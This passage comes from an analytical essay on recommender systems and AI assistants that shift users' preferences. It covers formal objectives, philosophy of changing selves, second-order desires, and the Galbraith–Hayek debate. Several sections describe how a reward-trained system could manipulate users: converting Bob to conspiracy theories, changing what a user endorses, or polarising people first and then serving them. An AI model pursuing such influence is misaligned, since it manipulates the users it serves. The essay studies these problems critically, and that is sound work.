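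| Constrained | Σ Rₜ(θₜ), using only policies under which θ develops as under π₀ | Current preferences are a good guide once influence is ruled out | Excludes good influence too |
| Myopic | Rₜ(θₜ), one step at a time | A system can't exploit later rewards that it ignores | Can still do harm for an immediate gain, and loses foresight |
| Privileged | Σ Rₜ(θ*), for one chosen θ* | Some states of mind are better judges | Someone has to choose θ* |
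| ParetoUD | Find a policy that every θ rates at least as high as π₀, and that no other such policy improves on for one θ without loss to another | No possible self should lose by the system's existence | Often allows only π₀ |

"UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, the condition that a policy scores at least as high as doing nothing under every θ. Pareto efficiency then excludes a policy if another one that meets this condition scores higher under some θ and lower under none.

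Carroll and colleagues work out the best policy for each objective in several examples. The table shows three of these examples, including the one where the user loses trust in her feed after seeing clickbait. It omits the privileged objective because the result depends on which θ* someone chooses.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
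| Final | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step | News |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| Constrained | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

The final objective is even worse for Bob than the real-time one. The assistant converts him even if it plans only one step ahead, because the changed Bob rates his own conversion at 100, while the original Bob would have rated being left alone at 10. The objective also gives a strange result for Derek. The assistant makes him a poet but stops encouraging him at the last step, so that he regains his old ambition in time to rate his years of poetry highly.

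The natural-shift objective, a version of which served as a penalty in the training experiments, fails in Derek's case. Without the assistant, he would have kept his ambition, so his "natural" preferences are the ones that favour poetry.

The privileged objective could work well if we knew which state of mind to trust. An obvious candidate is a reflective preference formed with full information, but Carroll and colleagues note that Roderick Firth, the philosopher who proposed judging things as an ideal observer would, thought such an observer would have to be omniscient. Even if θ* is well chosen, the person may never come to share it, as Derek's case shows.

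### Locking preferences in

The main danger of the initial objective is preference lock-in, as in the earlier example where a system draws Bob back to conspiracy theories he no longer wants. The term is adapted from "value lock-in", which writers on the long-term future use to describe a whole society's values becoming fixed.

A system can also lock in a person's preferences by preventing them from changing. Carroll and colleagues imagine this in a version of the video game *Overcooked*, where a robot and a human player make soup together. The player cares about the team's score and about which job she does, and doing a job makes her like it more. At first she likes only delivering plates of soup. On her way across the kitchen she could easily pick up an onion and drop it in a pot, which would raise the score. But then she would care about onions and plates equally, and would start choosing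 work that involved fewer plates. A robot that served her initial preferences would therefore block her from handling the onion.

A robot that served her real-time preferences would instead keep her away from the plates until she gave up and worked with onions. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes working with onions can do her preferred job more often.

A recommender could act like either robot by choosing what to show. If it served the preferences a user had on the day she joined, it could gain by withholding a documentary that might give her a new interest, whenever that interest would draw her away from things she rated highly at the time.

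### A veto for every possible self

ParetoUD avoids the harm to Bob and Derek by forbidding the system from doing anything that would be worse than inaction by any set of preferences the person could have. The system may not show Bob conspiracy theories, because the result would be worse than inaction by his original preferences. It also may not give Derek any encouragement, because that would be worse by the preferences he would have as a poet.

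In a feed, this can rule out almost everything. Suppose that the default feed shows five clips and five history videos, and that a user could be either a clip fan or a history fan. A clip fan gives each clip 1 point and each history video 0, and a history fan does the reverse. The default earns 5 points from each point of view. If the recommender shows ten clips instead, it earns 10 points by a clip fan's ratings but 0 by a history fan's, so ParetoUD forbids the change. This holds even if the user is a clip fan now and would remain one, because the test includes preferences that she could reach but never does. (The veto would disappear if, as a history fan, she would be happy for her clip-loving self to watch clips.)

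Each additional set of preferences a person could come to have may add a veto, without removing any existing ones. The system may still make changes that the person wouldn't mind under any of these preferences, such as replacing a video that won't play. ParetoUD then rules out inaction, because a better policy is available. But the more a person's preferences could shift, the fewer such changes there are likely to be.

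The test also does not guarantee that the person will be satisfied. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for. A system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and therefore drinks two. ParetoUD selects this policy, even though Charlie's rating of his situation falls from −1 to −5. The test compares two policies by one set of preferences at a time, so it does not count the fall from his old rating to his new one. Carroll and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether this outcome is acceptable.

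### Two stories with the same numbers

The constrained objective and ParetoUD had the best results for Bob, Derek and the clickbait user, but in all three cases the available influence was arguably bad and doing nothing (for the clickbait user, showing ordinary news) was a good choice. A personal-trainer example from Carroll and colleagues is different. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want it to while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her every time, even when she is tired.

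Diana's case has exactly the same numbers as Bob's, so every objective in the table treats them alike. Under the real-time and final objectives, the recommender converts Bob and the trainer nudges Diana. Under the others, the recommender leaves Bob alone and the trainer leaves Diana on the sofa. Anyone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the recommender should leave Bob alone can't get both results from a formula that uses only these numbers.

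We might doubt whether the trainer should nudge her, since she has asked it not to. We might also object that the model omits whatever makes the two cases different, such as false beliefs that Bob acquires and Diana doesn't. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on such omissions. But they doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant facts about a real user, and designers would still have to decide which facts were relevant.

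The comparison tests eight candidate objectives on a few small examples, with numbers that the researchers chose, so it doesn't prove that every possible objective must fail. It does show that better knowledge of users wouldn't be enough to fix these eight, because the examples assume that the system already knows all of a person's possible preferences and how its actions would change them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive notion of the best policy for a person whose preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic about finding acceptable policies, because people often manage to help each other without a theory of what would be best.

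### Past and future selves in philosophy

Philosophers have long discussed how a person should choose when her values have changed or will change. In Parfit's example, a man wanted for years to be a poet and has since lost the desire. Parfit distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that aren't. Someone who wants to swim this evening usually wants to do so only if she still feels like it then. The man's desire to be a poet had no such condition, so if past desires counted as much as present ones, he would have a strong reason to write poems now, which many people find hard to believe.

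In Carroll and colleagues' example, Derek still has his ambition and will lose it only if he acts on it. Even if we agreed that a desire stops counting once it is lost, we might still not know whether his assistant should encourage him today.

Past preferences may sometimes deserve weight. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) describes Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but now cares only about physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. Pettigrew argues that when a person benefits from a sacrifice their earlier self made, it is permissible, and sometimes obligatory, to give that earlier self's values some weight. On this view, merely having wanted something in the past might not be enough to give that preference weight now.

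Later preferences aren't decisive either. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a woman with a virus can try to become pregnant now or in three months. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. She would come to love that child too much to prefer having had another, but this is a poor reason not to wait. In another example, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel, and she will later prefer whichever option she didn't choose. Writing it would raise her literary standards until the book no longer met them, so she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had.

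Another problem is that people may not know what their later preferences will be. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a child, change what a person values and also teach her things she couldn't have learned otherwise. Before she becomes a parent, she can't know how much she would value being one. Pettigrew responds that she can assign a probability to each set of values she might come to have. Paul objects that if she bases the choice on evidence about other people, it won't be authentically hers. A platform with records of millions of users could estimate those probabilities better than most individuals can, but Paul's objection would still apply because the estimates would be based on other people.

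### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew's solution to the problem of changing values is to treat a person as a group of selves and take a weighted average of their values. For each possible course of events, the overall value is

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

where Uᵢ is the value that the self at time i gives to that course of events, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The person multiplies each U by its present probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

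For example, Pettigrew's Aneri is choosing between working in conservation and joining the police. Her present values favour conservation, but police work would make her value conformity more, until the job suited her slightly better than conservation suits her now. Suppose, with invented figures, that conservation is worth 6 by her present values and wouldn't change them, while police work is worth 2 by her present values and 7 by the values she would acquire. If her later values get weight w and her present values get 1 − w, police work is worth 2(1 − w) + 7w on average, which exceeds 6 only when w is more than 0.8. If only her later values counted, she would join the police for a gain of one point. The weighted average also takes account of how strongly she objects now.

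The weights can protect Bob in a similar way. If the system leaves him alone, all his selves have his original preferences, and each step is worth 10. If it converts him, and α is the weight of his original preferences, each step is worth

−100α + 100(1 − α) = 100 − 200α

which is less than 10 when α is above 0.45. A rule that gives half the weight to his original preferences would therefore leave him alone.

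But we still have to justify giving Bob's original preferences half the weight. If we instead weighted each moment of his life equally, which may seem fairer, the system could reduce the weight of his original preferences just by converting him early. He would then hold them for one step out of three, or one out of a hundred. In this example, weighting each moment equally gives the same totals as the real-time objective.

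Fixing the weight doesn't solve the problem if the system can also choose which later self will exist. Suppose another kind of content would make Bob so devoted that he rated each step at 300, while by his original preferences each step would also be worth −100. With equal weights, each step is worth 100, so the system again does better by converting him. Even if his original preferences had 90 per cent of the weight, a later self who rated each step above 1,000 would outweigh them. As long as later selves have any weight, a system can gain by creating sufficiently enthusiastic ones. Aneri also affects which self will exist, but she is choosing between two jobs and sets the weights herself, whereas a recommender may have thousands of ways to change a user, and its owner would set the weights.

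These calculations also require all the selves to use the same scale. Pettigrew compares this to averaging temperatures, where readings in Celsius and Fahrenheit shouldn't be mixed. If we divide all the changed Bob's ratings by ten, his preferences stay the same, since he still wants conspiracy theories and hates being without them. But each step after his conversion is then worth only 10, no more than leaving him alone, so converting him never makes up for the first loss of 100. We can't tell from his preferences alone which scale is right.

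The result also depends on how finely the options are described. Pettigrew imagines someone deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie. If the outcome of adopting is described only as "becoming Sophie's parent", every present and future self values it at 2 and not adopting at 1. If the description also includes whether Sophie is an introvert and what the parent will come to believe about this, the same rule with equal weights gives adoption a value of 0. This happens because the parent's later values depend on evidence about Sophie that doesn't exist yet. Pettigrew proposes describing the options in enough detail to cover everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. This is demanding even for one person's decision, and a recommender would have to do it for every user it might change.

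### Work since 2024

*Adaptive Alignment* (2024) considers how a system could keep up with changing preferences. It draws on a proposal by Hayes and colleagues (2021), in which users review the system's behaviour and adjust it by hand when their preferences change. This would help Blandine if her software still treated her as a musician. But Bob, once converted, would ask for more conspiracy theories, and someone would still have to decide whether that request should count.

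Kanwal and Tran respond more directly to the comparison of objectives, arguing that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. They propose that a system should instead maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits. It should not create too much conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper values, or lead her to an outcome she would regret, judged by her final preferences. It should not move her preferences too far or too fast compared with a baseline, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When her preferences are uncertain, it should favour keeping her options open.

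The limit on regret would protect Derek, who would hate being a poet, but not Bob, who would be glad he had been converted. The limit on false beliefs would protect Bob if the conspiracy theories were untrue, and would still allow the trainer to nudge Diana. The proposal can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the eight objectives treat alike, because it uses information about beliefs that their numbers don't include.

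Kanwal and Tran present their limits as one possible set and have not tested them on users. They accept that no one can say what a system should do without deciding which changes count as improvements. For example, one of their limits restricts how far preferences may move. If engineers measured that distance by the change in ratings, Bob and Diana would move equally far, so a limit strict enough to stop Bob's conversion would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana.

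## Can people's wishes about how they change serve as the target?

Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and Diana, who is tired, doesn't want to exercise. But Diana may wish she wanted to exercise, whereas Bob presumably doesn't wish to believe in conspiracy theories. The numbers that made their cases look identical don't reflect this difference. A recommender could take such wishes as its target, helping people change in the ways they want to and otherwise leaving their preferences alone.

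### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of such wishes in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a certain desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving so that he can understand his patients better, but who doesn't want to act on it. When a person does want a particular desire to determine what he does, Frankfurt calls this a second-order *volition*. For example, a man with a deadline may want his desire to concentrate to be the one he acts on.

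He then describes three addicts with equally irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it, so when he gives in, he takes the drug against his will. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted, and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade. All three take the drug, and no one could distinguish them by a record of what they take.

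People can also have wishes about what they will come to prefer. Someone might ask a feed to "help me come to enjoy longer articles" or tell it "do not make me angrier". Ashton and Franklin call second-order preferences "meta-preferences". One of them, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on the cooking. They distinguish this from a guilty pleasure, which a person may disapprove of without wanting to lose. People can also care about how a change happens. A user might want to acquire a taste for long articles by reading good ones, but not by having everything else hidden from her.

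### Welcome changes and manipulation

Suppose two users see the same recommendations for a month and come to like opera equally. One had hoped to, while the other would have objected if asked. A penalty on preference shifts, a frozen model and a path-specific objective would all treat these users alike. Ashton and Franklin conclude that such methods can't separate welcome shifts from manipulative ones without learning what users want their preferences to be. They add that a recommender can also wrong people by keeping them from acquiring a taste they want.

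Ashton and Franklin are right that we can't tell whether a change is welcome without knowing the person's wishes. Their claim about manipulation depends more on how they use the word. They describe manipulation as an outside party deliberately changing someone's preferences without that person's permission, so we have to know what the person has permitted. On another view, manipulation means deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. The first user could then complain if the app had won her over with invented reviews, even though she got the taste she wanted. Ashton and Franklin can accommodate this complaint, because they also count preferences about the method of change. But a system would then have to know which methods each user accepts, as well as which results.

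### What clicks leave out

Recommenders mostly learn from behaviour, which Brown thinks can't reveal second-order desires. He thinks being authentic partly means acting on desires one endorses on reflection. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. She goes to the office every day, just as a contented lawyer would. Brown argues that feeds frustrate their users' second-order desires by design, because they infer what people want from their behaviour.

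This is convincing for clicks and watch time, but some behaviour does reveal such desires. In their study of social media habits, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song also let people set limits on their own screen time that they couldn't easily override. Brown reports that 78 per cent of participants set binding limits and kept using them to the final weeks, although nobody paid them to. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. A computer can log when someone sets a limit, and setting one is good evidence that she wants to resist a desire she expects to have later.

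The experiment also comes close to testing wishes as a target, since the software applied limits that people had set in advance. But the limits were on how long people used their phones, not on what they came to like, and no recommender learned from those limits.

### Longer sessions that nobody wanted

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines a platform that wants to make its users happy but measures only their engagement. It compares the platform to a host whose guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may have loved them, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

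In their model, each user has two selves. The deliberate self decides whether to open the app, and has had enough after a certain number of items. The impulsive self reacts to each item as it comes. When an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next before the deliberate self can decide to leave. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v, the average value of an item to the deliberate self while it is still interested
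- W, the value of whatever she could have done with the time one item takes
- q, the chance after each item that the deliberate self is still interested
- p, the chance that an item draws the impulsive self on to another, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness"

If she uses the app at all, the averages are

items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the deliberate self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

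In each formula, the first term covers the items she wanted and the second covers those she watched after she had had enough. The unwanted items give the deliberate self nothing, and each costs it W. If the total benefit would be negative, she stays away. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, more moreish content has these effects:

| p | Items watched | Benefit to the deliberate self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
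| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.95 she would watch 29 items on an average visit and end up 9 points worse off than if she had stayed away, so she deletes the app. Until then, every change improves the platform's engagement figures.

The platform could also have lengthened her sessions by making content that held the deliberate self's interest for longer. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.95, she watches 20 items and gains 20 points. If q stays at 0.9 and p rises to about 0.91, she also watches 20 items, but gains nothing. Session length alone can't show which change the platform made.

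Moreishness can be good for her, because what makes an item hard to resist may also make it better. If the value of each item in the example were 2 + p, her deliberate self would do best with p at about 0.68. She would then watch about two more items than she meant to, and her benefit would be nearly 15 points instead of 10.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they want to spend on the platform and comparing their answers with how long they actually spend. If a user wanted 10 items and watched 14, the four extra items imply that p is 0.8. They warn against simply minimising the difference, because a user who never visits also has no regrets about her visits.

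People's tastes are fixed in this model, so the feed can't change them, yet engagement can still diverge from what people want. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the deliberate self's preferences are the user's actual ones, so the model doesn't show that the deliberate self is right.

### A rule that asks first

Suppose that one Sunday, on a screen with no recommendations, the midnight viewer gives her app the two instructions about longer articles and anger. The app could follow a rule with four steps:

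1. Record which changes she has endorsed.
2. For each possible slate, forecast how her tastes and moods would differ from those she would have under a baseline feed.
3. Reject the slate if it would move any of them noticeably in a direction she hasn't endorsed.
4. Rank the remaining slates by how much she would value them now.

Let Δᵢ(a) be the change that slate a is likely to cause in a taste or mood i, and let ε be the largest change that the app may ignore. A slate passes if, for every i, either |Δᵢ(a)| ≤ ε or she has endorsed a change in i in that direction. The table uses invented figures, with each taste and mood on a scale of 0 to 100 and an ε of 0.5.

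| Slate | Value to her tonight | Liking for long articles | Anger | Liking for clips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage clips | 9 | 0 | +2 | 0 | Rejected |
| Celebrity clips | 8 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Rejected |
| Some clips and one good long article | 7 | +1 | 0 | 0 | Shown |
| Baseline mix | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Passes, but ranks lower |
| Long articles only | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Rejected |

The last slate fails because ten long articles in one evening would put her off long articles. Celebrity clips also fail, even though she has said nothing against them, because the rule excludes anything she hasn't said she wants.

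The rule allows the change she asked for but doesn't reward it. If the baseline mix were worth 7.5 to her, the app would show it every night and she would never learn to enjoy longer articles. The app could add a bonus of one point for each point of endorsed change, which would raise the score of the slate with the long article to 8. The app would then have an incentive to change her preferences, which training methods are designed to remove, though in this case she has asked for the change.

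The rule also needs limits over time. If each night's slate increased her anger by 0.4 points, every slate would pass, but after a hundred nights she could be 40 points angrier. The tolerance therefore has to apply to the total change since she gave her instructions. She would also have to say how far the changes she wants should go, since someone who wants to enjoy longer articles may not want to lose patience with everything short.

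### Forecasts that nobody can make

A platform could estimate how much she will value a slate tonight. The three columns of forecast changes are much harder to fill in, because logs record choices rather than preferences. Ashton and Franklin similarly propose that a recommender ask for consent before it shows something likely to change a user's preferences, but this too requires the system to predict what the change will be. They compare their proposal to film classification, while acknowledging that a rating describes a film's content rather than its effect on viewers.

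The changes in the table are also too small to measure easily. If tastes are as hard to measure as the political attitudes in the YouTube experiments, detecting a shift of 0.5 points would take about 40,000 people for each kind of slate. Even then, the platform would know only the average effect. A long article that makes one reader more patient and bores another could have an average effect of zero, but applying the rule requires knowing how the article would affect the individual reader.

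Her own words also need interpreting. "Angrier" could refer to her mood at bedtime or to how quickly she loses her temper at work, and she may not mind being angry about a real injustice. It would be simpler to let her limit the content instead of its effects, for example by capping political posts at one in five. The platform could do that today, but she would have to work out how political posts affect her.

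### Changing the wish instead of the taste

Even with perfect forecasts, a system might gain by changing what the user endorses. Outrage clips are worth 9 points a night to her, and the best slate that passes is worth 7. Suppose ten nights of a different slate, worth only 5 points each, would persuade her that anger is a sign of moral seriousness, and she would then withdraw her instruction. If the rule doesn't track this belief, the slate passes. By the earlier break-even formula, the system recovers the loss by the twentieth night and gains 2 points every night after that.

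Ashton and Franklin accept that a recommender could gain permission to change users' preferences by changing their meta-preferences, and say that nobody knows how easy this would be. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences, though an event such as a chronic illness can change them. As with considered judgements, this stability would make the manipulation less worthwhile but wouldn't rule it out.

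The app could instead hold her to her original instructions, but that would lock in an old wish. Or it could protect her wishes the same way it protects her tastes, and allow them to change only if she had endorsed that change too.

Frankfurt's theory offers little help here because it concerns how a person's desires fit together, not where they came from. He thinks a willing addict takes the drug freely even if someone else deliberately addicted him, though that other person may also be fully responsible. Similarly, if a user wholly endorsed a taste that a feed had given her, she would be acting freely, on Frankfurt's account, when she indulged it. We would need another theory to judge whether the platform had wronged her.

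### Wishes about wishes

If the app may change her wishes about how she changes only with her endorsement, it needs to know which wishes she wants to have, and a system might change that too. People do have such third-order preferences, and Franklin and colleagues suggest that the desire to be consistent in one's ethics is one. But few people have views about their third-order preferences, and the app has to stop asking at some point.

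Frankfurt sees no theoretical limit to the series of higher-order desires, but thinks a person can end it without being arbitrary. Suppose someone wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate. He has then identified with that desire decisively. His commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no question remains about whether he wants to want it. Brown quotes Frankfurt's later remark that a person who decides to identify with a desire in this way "constitutes himself".

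In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson replies that this doesn't explain why second-order volitions have any special authority. They are desires too, so adding one to a conflict only increases the number of contenders, and a person may not care which of her second-order desires wins. If a decisive commitment settles the conflict, then the authority comes from the commitment, and people can commit themselves to a course of action without considering their desires at all, as Watson thinks they usually do. The midnight viewer would first ask herself how her evenings are best spent, and only then want her interest in history to prevail. In his view, her values represent her own point of view, and these are the principles and aims she would put forward in a calm moment when she wasn't deceiving herself.

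A designer can stop the regress in practice by asking users once how they want to change and accepting the answer. It is harder to justify giving that answer more weight than the user's late-night behaviour. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, as when someone loves soap operas but is slightly embarrassed about it. Frankfurt himself accepts that people can form second-order volitions capriciously. If the answer deserves more weight because it is a considered judgement, then wishes about change have the same strengths and weaknesses as other considered judgements.

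Requiring wholehearted commitment also does little to guard against influence. Once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he may be more committed to them than the midnight viewer has ever been to history. A system that looked for a lack of doubt in users could gain by removing their doubts.

### People without a settled wish

Many users have never considered whether they would like to enjoy longer articles. Others want to follow the news more closely but also to care about it less. Frankfurt says a person with an unresolved conflict of this kind may have no second-order volition. Brown adds that many users don't see the value of the controls platforms already give them, so the app may never receive an instruction.

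The rule's effect then depends on how it treats people who haven't said how they want to change. Treating them as refusing would block nearly every noticeable change, including the jazz listener's new taste for difficult records, while treating them as consenting would protect only people who have filled in the form. A platform could use different defaults for different changes, blocking increases in anger and allowing new tastes in music, but its staff would then be deciding which changes are good for people who haven't said.

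Brown is more hopeful, because he thinks recommendations can help people discover or form such wishes. He imagines Hao, a bisexual man who has been with his wife since his early twenties and seldom thinks about his attraction to men. Hao's feed starts to show him many posts aimed at LGBTQ+ people. He concludes that he behaves like a member of that community, and comes to want to explore this side of himself. Hao still decides for himself, but he might not have considered the question without the feed.

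Hao's conclusion could rest on a mistake. Perhaps the system chose those posts because he lives in the Castro, a neighbourhood of San Francisco with many LGBTQ+ residents. Brown's other example is Farah, who thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim but keeps seeing posts for conservative women. She decides that she must be behaving like a conservative, and starts seeing less of her conservative relatives. If the system only used her location, she has distanced herself from her family to overcome a trait she never had. Brown therefore wants recommenders that refer to "users like you" to explain which similarities they mean.

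An honest explanation would have helped Farah, but a wrong one could do harm, because people can come to accept a false account of their own views, as the Swedish voters did.

Brown's hope also conflicts with a strict version of the endorsed-direction rule. He notes that if Ellie House had controlled her feeds closely, she might never have seen the playlists that made her question her sexuality. If those playlists changed her preferences at all, she hadn't endorsed the change beforehand and could hardly have done so. A rule that treated a lack of endorsement as refusal would have filtered them out.

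### Endorsement before and after

The rule can now distinguish Bob from Diana. Bob never endorsed becoming a believer, so the recommender leaves him alone. If Diana said last Sunday that she would like to start enjoying exercise, the trainer may nudge her, even though she is too tired to want to exercise tonight.

Derek's case is harder because his earlier and later selves disagree. He would endorse being pushed towards poetry. A good forecast would show that he would also come to hate a poet's life, and the rule would block the push unless he endorsed that change too. But he wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, so he may well endorse both changes and regret it later.

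It makes sense to ask people before they change, because the change can't yet have influenced their answers. If the app asked Bob only after he had become a believer, he would approve of the change. But asking only beforehand ignores what people learn from the experience, such as what Derek would discover about being a poet.

The app could require both answers. It would start only with the user's agreement, make a small change, and ask again after a month before going further. Asking first would protect Bob, and asking again would let Derek stop. Requiring both would still rule out changes that people would be glad of but wouldn't have chosen, such as Diana's if she had never wished to enjoy exercise. The second question may also come too late to undo the first month's change. The midnight viewer might find that she now enjoys long articles, as she had hoped, but is bored by the clips she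 used to watch with her sister.

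## If all curation shapes preferences, is a recommender's influence special?

The midnight viewer's sister has probably influenced her taste in clips for years without asking permission. So have the friends whose favourite programmes became hers, and a history teacher influenced her other interest. If nobody objects to them, it may seem unfair to object to a feed. The argument runs as follows:

1. Editors, teachers, friends and shop windows all influence what people come to like.
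2. We don't usually think that this influence, by itself, wrongs people or makes their tastes worth less.
3. Any way of ordering items also influences what people come to like, including newest-first and random order.
4. So the fact that a recommender influences preferences is no objection to it.

We can call this the deflationary argument, because it makes the worry about feeds look smaller. Its conclusion is narrow, since a recommender might still influence people in some objectionable way that teachers and friends don't. Anyone who wants to conclude that feeds are harmless has to rule that out.

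### Wants that production creates

Economists had a similar dispute long before recommender feeds existed. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) argued that people's wants can't justify producing more goods if production creates those wants. Suppose demons filled a man every morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots. It would make sense to find him some. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and trying to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might ask whether he should get rid of the demons instead.

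According to Galbraith, production creates wants in two ways. People want what their neighbours have, and advertisers persuade them to want new things. He objected that the process of satisfying wants also produces them, not that some wants have strange or frivolous origins. He compared economists who ignore this to a humanitarian who keeps raising money for hospital beds and doesn't notice that the town doctor is running people over to keep the beds full.

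If a feed has made the viewer fonder of clips, the hour she spends on them isn't evidence that the feed serves her well, just as full beds aren't evidence that the town needed a bigger hospital. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of a similar risk with chatbots, which it calls "preference laundering". Over long use, a system's own objectives become part of what its users want, so it appears to be serving their wishes.

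Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agreed that most wants have social origins. He thought the innate ones were probably limited to food, shelter and sex, but he denied that the others are therefore unimportant. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and his own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. Schools try to give children a taste for literature. If wants were unimportant whenever production had created them, all the arts would be unimportant too.

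Hayek's examples support the second premise, since they show that a want can matter even if other people created it. But they don't fully answer Galbraith. People can learn to enjoy slot machines as well as novels, so our only reason for valuing something can't be that people have learned to enjoy it.

Hayek also conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want. He thought no producer could, because each competes with all the others and because consumers follow one another's example more than any producer's efforts. But a recommender chooses which of the competing offers a user sees and, on a social network, which of her friends' examples she sees. Influences that Hayek described as uncoordinated therefore pass through a single ranking. The user still has other apps and people to talk to, though, and the effects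 measured in experiments fall far short of determining what anyone wants.

### Somebody has to choose an order

The third premise resembles a claim that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made about what they later called choice architecture, the setting in which people make decisions. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), they imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could arrange the food to make customers as well off as possible, at random, to make them as obese as possible, or to match what they would choose on their own. The last policy may be impossible to follow, although it sounds the most respectful, because if customers' choices depend on the arrangement, there may be nothing they would choose "on their own".

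No feed is neutral. A newest-first feed favours people who post often, and simulated users' tastes drifted even when the recommender picked items at random. However, the cafeteria example is mainly evidence about choices, and a new menu can change what people choose without changing their tastes.

Even if some influence is unavoidable, its amount and direction can be changed. Of the cafeteria director's four policies, Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone would advocate the random arrangement or the fattening one. They want her to help customers choose well while leaving every dish available. A recommender trained on engagement follows a fifth policy, the equivalent of arranging the food in whatever order gets customers to eat the most. Competition limits this to some extent, since a cafeteria that serves terrible food will lose its customers. But Sunstein and Thaler add that a director may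 still have a lot of freedom where customers' preferences are not well formed.

### Comparing feeds with editors and advertisers

Critics of feeds can accept all this and still argue that a recommender influences people differently from a human curator. One proposed difference is that a recommender can earn reward by changing people, though advertisers can too. A later edition of Galbraith's book puts total advertising expenditure in 1987 at about $110 billion, though not all of that was spent on creating wants. A tabloid editor also gains if a year of crime stories makes readers want more of them. We could even apply the counterfactual test for user tampering to the editor by asking whether he would print the same stories if they had no effect on his readers' later tastes.

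A recommender's influence still differs from other curation in who chooses the change. A teacher wants pupils to like poetry because she thinks it is worth liking, and a soap company wants people to like its soap. Training on engagement can reward any change that increases it, so a feed might give users a taste that nobody at the company running it chose or would defend.

A recommender also adapts to each individual. A good salesman does this too, perhaps better than any recommender, but he can serve only a few people at a time. An editor reaches millions but has to print the same front page for all of them. Suppose a quarter of a tabloid's readers could get hooked on crime stories, a quarter on royalty, a quarter on football and a quarter on health scares. A front page devoted to one of these subjects can hook only a quarter of the readers, while a recommender that correctly predicts each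 reader's subject could hook all of them.

Recommenders can also personalise timing. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, point out that people see a billboard only when they drive past it, while an app can send a notification when someone is most likely to give in. They cite a 2017 newspaper report of a leaked Facebook document, which allegedly described how the company could detect when teenagers felt insecure or useless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at them. A feed can therefore adapt to each person, as a salesman does, while reaching as many people as a newspaper. How much this adds to its influence is an empirical question that the experiments on X and YouTube don't answer, because they didn't isolate the effect of personalisation.

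Recommenders also get more frequent and detailed feedback than editors do. Editors adjust the paper in response to sales, but they can't tell from a day's figure which story sold it or to whom, and they get only about 365 such figures a year. If the midnight viewer watches 40 clips a night, her feed gets 14,600 responses a year from her alone. An app can also react within seconds. Susser and colleagues' longer article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), describes how Uber's app responded when drivers tried to log off, for example by telling them that they were $10 away from making $330. The difference is one of degree, but it is large. Frequent, detailed feedback could help a system discover a strategy that requires several steps with poor immediate results, such as the simulated recommender's method of polarising users first and serving them later. An editor would struggle to find such a strategy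 from daily sales figures.

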